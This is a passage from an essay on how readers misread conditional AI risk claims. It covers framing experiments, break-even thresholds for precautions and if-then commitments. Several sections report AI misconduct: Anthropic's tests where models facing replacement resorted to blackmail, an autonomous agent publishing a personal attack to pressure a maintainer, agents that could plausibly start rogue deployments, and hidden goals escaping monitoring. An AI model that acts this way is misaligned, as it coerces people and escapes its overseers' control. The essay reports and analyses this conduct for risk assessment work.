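The "and" reading could mislead people in either direction when they read a risk report. Someone who judges the example sentence this way will find it only 1.6% probable and may dismiss a sound warning about monitoring. Someone who trusts the report and sees "80%" beside the sentence may conclude there is an 80% chance that the system has hidden goals *and* monitoring misses them, which is fifty times too high. The card experiments showed only the first kind of mistake, because participants worked out the probability themselves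 instead of interpreting an expert's figure.

Later studies also found the "and" reading, but participants readily moved away from it. In one study that López-Astorga and colleagues review, Paolo draws two cards from a set containing a 3, a 6 and an 8. Participants judged how likely it was that "If Paolo has the 8 then he has the 3." Half gave the probability that he has both cards, one in three, and 42% gave the conditional probability that he has the 3 given that he has the 8, one in two. In a study with dice, the share of answers matching the conditional probability rose from about 40% at the start to about 80% by the end.

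*Understanding Conditionals in the East* (Nakamura, Shao and colleagues, 2018) discusses an explanation for this. When a puzzle is unfamiliar, people may count the cases of "p and q" because that takes fewer mental steps than first setting aside every case without p. The paper reports that about 15% of participants in a French study gave the "and" answer for coloured chips, but that such answers are "not found at all" for everyday conditionals such as "If global warming continues, then Hamburg will be flooded."

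"Not at all" may be too strong. López-Astorga and colleagues reanalysed a study in which participants made three estimates for sentences like "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". On average, 1.9 of the three were closer to the conditional probability and 1.1 to the probability that both events would happen. Some estimates will be closer to the wrong figure by chance, so this doesn't mean a third of people misread the sentence. Still, the hidden-goals sentence is much more like the one about Hamburg than the one about yellow cards, so the card experiments are only weak evidence that readers will take it to mean that both parts are true.

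Readers seem to make a different mistake with realistic sentences. Evans, Handley and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding causal conditionals*, gave 160 students everyday causal conditionals and found no group that read "if p then q" as "p and q". But students with lower scores for general intelligence were rather likely to assume that it also means "if q then p". A reader who made this mistake with the running example would infer that the system had hidden goals from hearing that monitoring had missed something serious.

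The size of that error depends on how probable the premise is. Suppose, as in the first section, that serious harm has a 0.5% chance without hidden goals and an 80% chance with them. If harm happens, the probability that the system has hidden goals rises to 77% if it was 2% beforehand, but only to 14% if it was 0.1%. Readers can't work out either figure from a report that gives only the 80%.

### Treating the first stage as over

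Tversky and Kahneman, whose work on Linda the bank teller came up earlier, also studied how people choose when a gamble has an uncertain first stage. In their best-known version, the first stage ends the game with nothing 75% of the time. Players who get through it receive either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, but they must choose between these before the game begins. As Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, point out, this amounts to choosing between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. They gave three versions of the choice to three groups of about 80 people, and one participant in ten played for real money:

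| The choice | Chose the $30 option | Chose the $45 option |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45 | 78% | 22% |
| The same, but only after getting through the first stage | 74% | 26% |
| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 42% | 58% |

People in the second group chose almost as if they had already got through the first stage. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect, because the $30 attracts people as if it were certain, although they probably won't get it.

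They found the same effect with deaths. In one problem, a disease threatened lives only if a particular virus carried it, and the chance of that was 10%. If the virus did carry it, 75 people would certainly die under one programme, and there was an 80% chance that 100 would die under the other. People's preferences were the same as when the virus was certain, but differed from those of people who saw the overall chances, which were 10% for losing 75 lives and 8% for losing 100.

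A conditional risk claim resembles this gamble, since it also describes a first stage that probably won't happen and what follows if it does. But ignoring the first stage isn't always a mistake. It affects both options in the gamble equally, so making the same choice in the first two versions is reasonable. The inconsistency is between the second and third versions, which offer identical chances. An engineer choosing between two monitors for hidden goals can ignore the 2%, because it applies equally to both. A manager deciding whether to spend money on hidden goals or on misuse needs to account for it, and the pseudocertainty effect would distort that decision.

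It could also make a safeguard look better than it is. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine more when told that it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than when told that it worked half the time. "This monitor catches every system with hidden goals" likewise sounds like complete protection. With the figures above, such a monitor would cut the total risk of serious harm from 2.1% to 0.5% if the premise has a probability of 2%, but only from 0.58% to 0.5% if that probability is 0.1%.

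### Imagining the outcome

Picturing the events in a long conditional scenario may be enough to change readers' estimates of how likely they are. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll also asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect.

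Asking some participants to explain the imagined event as well as picture it made no difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine, whether or not people have thought of causes for it.

Nobody told these students that Carter would win, so the experiment shows that a supposition can shift a forecast even when nobody misreads "if". A vivid scenario about hidden goals could therefore make the premise seem more probable even if the writer begins every sentence with "suppose". The size of this effect is much less clear. Carter and Ford were closely matched, and a student with no firm view could easily lean either way. A reader who starts out giving hidden goals a 2% probability has more reason to resist, and one of Carroll's measures showed no change.

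### Confidence mistaken for likelihood

The IPCC tells its authors to keep likelihood and confidence separate, but a survey of those authors suggests that even they find this hard. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 online survey of experts working on the panel's Sixth Assessment Report and related special reports. About 350 opened the survey, though many skipped questions. Respondents gave a range of probabilities for each combination of a likelihood term ("likely" or "very unlikely") and a confidence level ("high" or "medium"), once on its own and once in a real sentence from an IPCC report.

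The level of confidence should not have changed what the likelihood terms meant, but it did. With "medium confidence", the experts gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. Kause and colleagues then counted how many ranges fell inside the panel's official one:

| Combination | Ranges that matched the guidance |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
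| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The count is a little strict. An expert who read "likely, medium confidence" as 60–95% counted as wrong because the official range starts at 66%, although widening a range when the evidence is weaker is sensible. The guidance also says authors should normally have high confidence before they state a likelihood, so the "medium" combinations are unusual. But the people surveyed write the reports, and 87% of the physical scientists among them said they knew the guidance well, so ministers and journalists are unlikely to do better.

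Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on AI reports because it used real assessment language and expert readers. A report might call hidden goals "very unlikely (medium confidence)" and the failure of monitoring "likely (medium confidence)". If readers moved both towards 50%, they would overrate the premise and underrate the mechanism, but the two errors wouldn't cancel. Someone who read the premise's probability as 10% instead of 2%, and the mechanism's as 70% instead of 80%, would get a joint probability of 7% instead of 1.6%.

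### Epidemics and emissions

Experiments isolate one mistake at a time. Public disputes are messier, and in some of them the original writers share the blame.

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published estimates of how many people Covid-19 might kill. The team expected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no control measures and people didn't change their behaviour, a premise it called unlikely in the same passage. It also modelled various countermeasures and projected far fewer deaths under them.

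Britain went into lockdown a week later. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths in the UK might now stay below 20,000. Some commentators reported this as a retreat from 510,000. Ferguson answered that he had not revised his assessment of what an uncontrolled epidemic would do, but critics later cited the larger number as a failed prediction.

The critics were mostly at fault here. The condition was plainly stated, and since it never came true, the actual death toll can't show whether 510,000 was right. They would have had a better case against the estimate of 20,000 deaths. Its premise, a lockdown, did come true, and hospital deaths alone passed that figure within about a month. Critics could also have tested the assumptions behind the larger estimate, such as that the virus would kill 0.9% of the people it infected. An unlikely premise makes a conditional claim harder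 to refute, but the evidence for its mechanism can still be checked.

Responsibility is more evenly shared in the case of RCP8.5, a climate scenario from around 2011. Its developers assumed no climate policy, a fast-growing population, slow technical progress and a large expansion of coal use. They meant it to represent the high end of possible emissions. But many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", which suggests that the world will follow it unless people do something new.

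In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was misleading. The scenario needed coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, and it led to nearly 5°C of warming, whereas existing policies pointed to about 3°C. The IPCC had been more careful, writing in 2014 that emissions without further efforts to limit them would lie between RCP8.5 and a lower scenario. But journalists hadn't invented the phrase, which the scenario's developers had used in 2011.

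Here the claim stayed conditional, but "if coal use rises fivefold" became the more believable "if nothing changes". A risk report could do the same by calling hidden goals its "baseline scenario", which makes the premise sound like the expected case.

### A year in a title

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems speed up AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The year was Kokotajlo's modal forecast, the single year he thought most likely, and not his median, the date by which he thought the event had an even chance of having happened.

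The most likely year for an event can be far from the median. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has an 80% chance of not happening that year, and the median is the end of 2029.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the story's co-authors, discloses that Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 while the group was writing, and that the group kept 2027 partly because the date "would be annoying to change". Other members had later medians. The post suggests thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

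When the group released a new model with later dates, several newspapers and magazines reported that it had backed down. *Inc.* ran a headline that began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The headline misstated the probability, gave the wrong year and left out the condition. According to the launch post, AI could move against people as early as 2030, and only if it turned out to be misaligned.

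The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group said that it had never been confident in the 2027 date and that journalists had compared its old modal year, 2027, with its new medians. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 instead makes the delay look a year longer. Some articles had also reported the default output of the group's website as Kokotajlo's forecast, although it used a colleague's settings.

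Critics of *AI 2027* answer that it came with research supplements, simulation code and a year in its title, so readers could reasonably take it for a forecast. The group conceded part of this, admitting that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently, and changed the website's default. Journalists who wrote that the group had been sure of 2027 were wrong, but the title gives a date and no probability, so a reader who saw only the title couldn't tell whether 2027 was the most likely year or the median.

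### A missing "plausibly" and a missing test

Some accounts of METR's Frontier Risk Report dropped a hedge rather than an "if", which the original sentence did not contain. METR judged that AI agents inside four companies in February and March 2026 "plausibly had" the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video and transcript from a careers charity, gives the conclusion as "AI models now have the means, the motive, and the opportunity" to do so. This version omits "plausibly", and its "now" moves a finding about February and March to the middle of May.

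The same introduction explains that the models couldn't yet do meaningful damage, and a later passage says only that a model "might" be able to start a small deployment under certain conditions. Anyone who watched to the end would have got roughly the right idea, so the error matters more for people who read only the opening and repeat it.

*Reasoning about possibilities*, a paper on how people think about what may be true, predicts this kind of slip. According to the paper, people who hear that something is possible first picture it happening, and need more effort to picture it not happening. Those who stop at the first picture will mistake the possibility for a fact. METR also made the hedge easy to drop by giving no probability. Someone writing a summary can shorten "plausibly had" to "had" without noticing, but would be unlikely to overlook "had, with a probability of about 40%" (an invented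 figure).

Headlines about Anthropic's blackmail tests left out the fact that they were tests. In 2025 the company placed its own and other developers' models in an invented workplace, where the information available to them showed that someone planned to replace them and included compromising details about that person. In one version, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. That figure is a conditional probability, and its premise is a situation that researchers constructed to see what would happen. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

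The coverage was better than its reputation, because both TechCrunch and the BBC explained in their articles that the behaviour came from testing. Their headlines left this out. TechCrunch's was that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The BBC's "if" gives one condition, but not the most important one, that the behaviour occurred in a test. People who shared either headline without the article passed on a claim about the real world that Anthropic had never made.

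Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) took more care to prevent this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which describes further failures in simulated workplaces. They write near the top that "these are not real-world incidents", and explain that they looked for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models. They also note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so anyone who quotes the 96% as a fact about current models leaves out when the result was obtained as well as the test that produced it.

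Such behavior has also occurred outside tests. Lynch and colleagues recount a case in which a volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This incident shows that the premise isn't purely artificial, but a single case doesn't make the simulated 96% a real-world rate.

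### A premise that people can make false

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional whose premise is a human choice. They want governments to ban superhuman AI, so they wrote the book to help keep that premise false. The title could therefore be correct even if nobody dies.

In *Wired*, Steven Levy proposed changing "would" to "will" in the book's subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, because even the two writers didn't expect the world to take the steps needed to prevent this. The change turns the conditional into a forecast, but I don't count it as a careless misreading, because Levy added the judgment that the premise was likely, based on what he understood the writers to believe.

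Other reviewers disputed the conditional itself. In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker objected that the book offers no evidence-based case for its claims. Bentham's Bulldog disputed both the conditional and its premise, since two of the steps in the five-step estimate described earlier were about whether people would build the technology at all or shut it down.

The title itself leaves out one condition, that the builders use methods like today's. A reader who knows only the title might think the claim covers every possible method.

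When people can choose whether the premise comes true, a forecast like Levy's can also turn out wrong because they took it seriously. If enough readers believe that someone will build superintelligence and that it will kill them, they may stop anyone from building it. Developers have only partial control over whether a system has hidden goals, since they can change how they train it but can't simply decide that it has none.

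### Wordings that help

The clearest evidence favours stating the combined probability. When Tversky and Kahneman multiplied the gamble's two stages together and stated the overall chances, the share of people choosing the $30 fell from 74% to 42%. The rewording removed the false appearance of certainty without any instruction or training. In the running example, that means writing "There is a 1.6% chance that this system pursues hidden goals and monitoring fails to catch it." The experiment shows that readers are likely to treat such a sentence differently from the conditional alone, but it measured choices between bets, so it doesn't prove that they would judge the danger correctly.

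Printing numbers beside verbal terms also helps. Kause and colleagues recommend it for IPCC reports, partly because of a study in which David Budescu and colleagues tested the format on members of the public in 24 countries. People's interpretations came closer to the official ranges when the text included those ranges, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)", than when it gave only the words.

The position of the number may matter too. López-Astorga and colleagues report that when people were asked directly for the probability of the claim about Paolo's cards and thought aloud, they immediately rearranged the question. They first supposed that he had the 8, then asked how probable the 3 was, which makes the conditional probability easier to find. This suggests writing "If the system pursues hidden goals, there is an 80% chance that monitoring will fail", with the number after the "if", instead of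 "We are 80% confident that if the system pursues hidden goals, monitoring will fail." The evidence is thinner here, since it comes from how people handled a question about cards and not from a comparison of two sentences in a report.

No published experiment seems to have tested any of these wordings on claims about AI. A developer could run one before its next risk report by giving randomly chosen groups of readers the conditional alone, the conditional with a probability for its premise, or both of these with the combined probability. Each reader would say how likely it is, according to the report, that the system has hidden goals, and how likely it is that the system has hidden goals that monitoring will miss. The second and third groups should answer 2% to the first question and 1.6% to the second. The first group has no basis for either answer, so its most useful result would be the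 number of readers who say 80%.

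## What a decision-maker needs to know about the premise

People often act on a conditional claim without estimating how likely its premise is. Hardly anyone works out the chance of a kitchen fire before buying a smoke alarm, because the alarm is cheap and a fire could kill them. An assessor can make this reasoning exact by calculating how likely the premise must be for a precaution to be worth taking.

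### The break-even probability

Let L be the loss if the system pursues hidden goals and monitoring fails. The expected loss is P(H) × P(F|H) × L. If a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of that loss, it is worth taking when

P(H) × P(F|H) × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by everything except P(H) gives the break-even probability:

P(H) > C / (P(F|H) × r × L)

Suppose an outside audit costs $1 million, the harm would cost $1 billion, and the audit would prevent half of it. In millions of dollars, the threshold is

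1 / (0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000) = 1/400 = 0.25%

The audit is worth paying for to anyone who thinks the system has more than a 0.25% chance of pursuing hidden goals. It saves $8 million on average if the chance is 2%, the example's central figure, but only $400,000 if the chance is 0.1%, which is less than the audit costs.

At 20%, the top of the range, it would save $80 million. A precaution that works as well as this audit is therefore worth buying at any probability in the range if it costs less than $400,000, and at none if it costs more than $80 million. In either case, the conditional claim and a rough range for the premise are enough to decide. For prices in between, the decision-maker also needs to know whether the probability of H is above or below the threshold, but nothing more precise.

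The threshold itself depends on the mechanism, which is the better-supported half of the claim. If the probability that monitoring fails is anywhere from 60% to 95%, the threshold moves only between 0.33% and 0.21%. An assessor can therefore print it without taking a position on H:

> An outside audit is worth its cost to anyone who puts the chance that this system pursues hidden goals above about one in 400. This assumes that the harm would cost $1 billion, that monitoring would miss it 80% of the time, and that the audit would prevent half the loss.

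A regulator who puts H at 5% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.5% can both see that they should support the audit. Readers who are unsure how likely H is should compare the threshold with the weighted average of the probabilities they find credible. They can't make this comparison with a verbal rating, such as Anthropic's "low" or "very low".

The audit may also prevent harm unrelated to hidden goals. In the first section's example, the chance of serious harm without hidden goals is 0.5%, an expected loss of about $5 million. An audit that prevented a fifth of that loss would pay for itself even if H were certainly false. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which are in effect precautions with a threshold of zero.

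### Where the threshold misleads

People who agree about H may still disagree about the loss:

| Loss if monitoring fails | Break-even probability of H |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.5% |
| $1 billion | 0.25% |
| $10 billion | 0.025% |

Someone who puts H at 2% should refuse the audit if the loss is $100 million and buy it if the loss is $1 billion. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A developer that would bear only $50 million of a $1 billion loss has a threshold of 5% if it ignores everyone else's share. *Choosing in the Dark* (Baldwin, 2018) studies climate policy, where people don't know the probabilities and also disagree about how to weigh risk, inequality and the distant future. Baldwin uses a model to find as much agreement as possible between different decision theories and measure the disagreement that remains. Baldwin calls a choice "dismal" if a lot remains, and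 finds that this is true of climate policy. A report can't remove these disagreements, but it can print several thresholds, as in the table, so that readers can see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

The threshold also compares the audit only with doing nothing. If P(H) is 2%, the audit saves $8 for every dollar spent, but the same money might save $20 per dollar if spent on preventing misuse. The audit does better than that only if P(H) exceeds 5%, which is twenty times the threshold. Choosing between the two requires an actual estimate of P(H), and one for misuse as well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly notes that scenarios in general are hard to use for prioritising safeguards or weighing policy options without probabilities.

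The formula supports Roache's view that a severe outcome can deserve preparation even when it is improbable, but it sets no limit on how improbable. If the loss were a quadrillion dollars, the threshold would be one in 400 million, and no evidence could show whether H's probability is above or below that. If the loss were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and every precaution against every imaginable catastrophe would be worth any price. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, argue that even human extinction doesn't merit infinite negative utility. Their argument rules out the infinite case but not the quadrillion-dollar one. Reporting a threshold far below any probability that people can estimate gives the false impression that the calculation has settled something.

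### Commitments that wait for the premise

A developer can also put off the decision and promise to act if the premise turns out to be true. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release such a model only in ways that reliably prevented users from getting that help, and would have to store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

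People who disagree about the premise can agree to such a commitment. Those who expect the capability soon also expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote expect to pay for little more than testing. Similarly, in the audit example, before anyone knows whether H is true, a person who puts its probability at 0.1% would pay at most $400,000 to halve the loss, and a person who puts it at 20% would pay up to $80 million. If they learned that H was true, both would pay up to $400 million.

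Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary commitments to be enough in the long run. He also suggests that early ones could contain an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a rival that wasn't following the commitments came close to building more capable models. The clause makes it easier to sign up, but in a close race it could release the developer just when the premise comes true. Karnofsky now focuses on designing one such set of commitments, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as an employee of the company, according to the Berkman Klein Center's staff profile *Holden Karnofsky*.

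The approach suits capabilities better than hidden goals. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six triggers, all of which are capabilities. Testers can look for a capability by giving a model tasks and trying hard to get its best performance. They can also leave a margin for error by triggering the safeguards when a model seems to be getting close. Hidden goals are harder to test for because a system that has them looks well behaved.

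Suppose the developer promises to withdraw the system if monitoring discovers hidden goals. In the running example, the promise takes effect in the 4 of 1,000 possibilities in which monitoring catches hidden goals in time. It does nothing in the 16 that end in serious harm, because in those monitoring fails. Changing the promise's threshold or wording can't fix this as long as the trigger depends on the same monitoring that might fail.

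Karnofsky concedes that even for capabilities, it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. For hidden goals, the best fix is to choose a trigger that testers can observe, such as the ability to do serious damage if the system did have such goals. Anthropic did something like this when it tied its fuller case about misalignment to a model's ability to do AI research. But a developer that does this pays for safeguards on every capable system, including the 98% that have no hidden goals. Whether those safeguards are worth the money depends again on P(H), so people who disagree about H can no longer postpone that debate.

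### Triggers that move

A commitment also has little value if developers don't act when its trigger is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI system showing what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretending to be aligned. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met all of its triggers, so companies should pause development as if they had made those promises. This is a weak argument for a pause, because nobody agreed to these triggers, and "what looks like" deception covers staged tests as well as real incidents. But the post does show how a premise that once seemed dramatic can come true so gradually that no single step seems like the time to stop.

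In his review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz complains that companies change the triggers themselves. If a model technically crosses a leading developer's threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He notes that Anthropic has reworded its thresholds, and that the one for novel biological weapons now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count it.

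His complaint is partly a prediction, but he also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good so far. He also accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since nobody would write strict rules that could never be relaxed. But he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a particular release depends on the change.

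An if-then commitment works as a compromise because both sides agree on the trigger before they know who is right. If the company that would pay for the safeguards can rewrite the trigger once a model approaches it, the people who thought the premise likely have given up their case for acting now and received nothing in return. A company could still correct bad rules by applying each change only to models it hasn't yet trained and publishing the old wording beside the new.

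### Questions that would narrow the premise

A decision-maker who can neither act on the threshold nor wait for a trigger can try to learn more about the premise. The Forecasting Research Institute designed conditional trees, a method for finding informative questions, for this kind of problem. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then to name earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome.

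To score a question, they measured how far its answer would be expected to move a forecaster's estimate. If Q is the earlier event and U the final outcome, the value of information is

VOI = P(Q) × D(P(U|Q), P(U)) + P(not Q) × D(P(U|not Q), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability has moved. For a move from *q* to *p*, it is

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

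They then divided the result by the highest score possible for that forecaster, which a question would get if its answer settled the matter.

The same method works for H. Suppose an assessor puts H at 2% and considers two questions. The first is whether auditors of a similar system will find, within a year, a concealed goal that nobody planted. The assessor gives this a 5% chance, and would raise H to 20% if it happened and lower it to about 1.1% if it didn't, so the question scores 18% of the maximum. The second is whether a dramatic event will happen that would raise H to 90% but has only a 0.1% chance. It scores about 3%, because the assessor will almost certainly learn nothing from it. The interviewers noticed that experts tended to suggest events of the second kind.

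Eight superforecasters scored a selection of the questions, and seven of them also scored popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 questions from the trees scored higher than all ten popular questions. The ninefold advantage mentioned earlier, for questions with answers due by 2030, was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Among later questions, those from the trees were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

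These averages depend heavily on a few answers. The best-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. It averaged 3.6% of the maximum, but one forecaster's score was 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Two of the forecasters also roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk within a year, a bigger change than they and their colleagues expected from most of the questions. The study is reasonable evidence that interviewing experts produces better questions than picking popular ones, but it doesn't reliably show which question is best.

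One question close to H was whether, by 2030, experts or developers would conclude after a costly incident that a leading company's AI system had behaved deceptively. The superforecasters, who were sceptical about extinction, gave this a 32% chance on average and would have roughly tripled their estimates of the risk if it happened. A separate group of concerned experts gave it a 66% chance and would have raised their estimates by only about a tenth, presumably because they already expected something like it. The same incident could therefore bring the two groups closer together even though the experts would learn little from it.

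A question can score highly and still be useless for a particular decision. The question about auditors finding a concealed goal would leave H at either 20% or 1.1%. Both are above the $1 million audit's threshold of 0.25%, so the decision-maker should buy that audit whatever the answer. If the audit cost $10 million instead, the threshold would be 2.5%. The decision-maker would refuse the audit at 2% but buy it at 20%, when it would save $80 million. Waiting for the answer would then be worth 5% × ($80 million − $10 million), or $3.5 million, provided that waiting did no harm. Assessors should therefore look for questions whose answers could move H across a threshold, even if they would learn more about H from other questions.

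### Choosing which conditionals to report

Printing a threshold lets the assessor leave the judgement about H to the reader. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) gives a philosophical argument for doing this. The ideal is that scientists shouldn't rely on moral or political values to justify their findings. Critics such as Heather Douglas argue that scientists who advise governments can't avoid relying on them. If toxicologists wrongly report that dioxins cause cancer, the government may shut down useful industries for nothing, and if they wrongly report that dioxins are safe, people may fall ill. How much evidence they should demand before reporting either result depends on the moral question of which mistake is worse.

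Betz answers that scientists don't have to choose between the two reports. They can give a range, say that an outcome is possible, or move a doubtful assumption into the "if" part of a conditional so that they no longer assert it. He thinks they can keep weakening a finding in these ways until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. His model is the IPCC's guidance note, under which authors choose what kind of statement to make based on how much they know. He imagines a frank scientist who tells politicians which consequences of each policy are possible and which can be ruled out, then leaves them to decide how much risk to accept.

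Douglas had already argued that even a statement of uncertainty rests on a judgement that the uncertainty has been assessed accurately enough. Betz replies that a sufficiently cautious statement leaves no doubt worth worrying about. He is probably right that such statements exist, but caution can make them useless. "Monitoring would fail between 35% and 95% of the time" is much less likely to be wrong than "80%", and still keeps the audit's threshold between 0.21% and 0.57%. "It is possible that this system pursues hidden goals" is even less likely to be wrong, but it is true of almost any advanced system and so can't help anyone choose between them.

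A stronger reply is that deciding which findings to keep and which to make prominent is an ethical choice, since it can leave some people without the information they need. Elabbar (2023) argues this in *The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice*, comparing scientific advisers to museum curators, who can display only a fraction of what they own and must decide what visitors see first. In one IPCC assessment, eight chapters on regional climate risks were reduced to a single table in the final summary for policymakers. In the next assessment, 12 of the 16 chapters in one volume exceeded their page limits in the first draft, and some had to be cut by more than half.

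The choice of which conditional findings to report can influence readers even if each finding is beyond dispute. Pielke, in *Making Sense of Science in Policy and Politics*, points to a set of 26 climate scenarios drawn from the 1,815 in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. Each describes what would follow if emissions took a certain path, and the IPCC gave none of them a probability. The choice of 26 still affects which futures governments plan for. Similarly, an AI developer could publish ten true conditionals about misuse and none about hidden goals, or the reverse. The two choices could leave readers with opposite impressions without the developer asserting that any premise is true.

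Betz's argument therefore defends the conditional claims themselves but not the choice of which ones to include. An assessor has to choose, but can state the rule for choosing and let readers object. The break-even calculation suggests including a conditional claim if the plausible range for its premise extends above the threshold for some precaution that people could actually take. The hidden-goals premise qualifies because its range extends to 20% and the audit's threshold is 0.25%. If the range stopped at 0.01%, it would not qualify, even with the same mechanism, stakes and precaution. The rule still depends on assumptions about what counts as a loss and who bears it, but publishing them would let the people who might suffer the loss challenge them.
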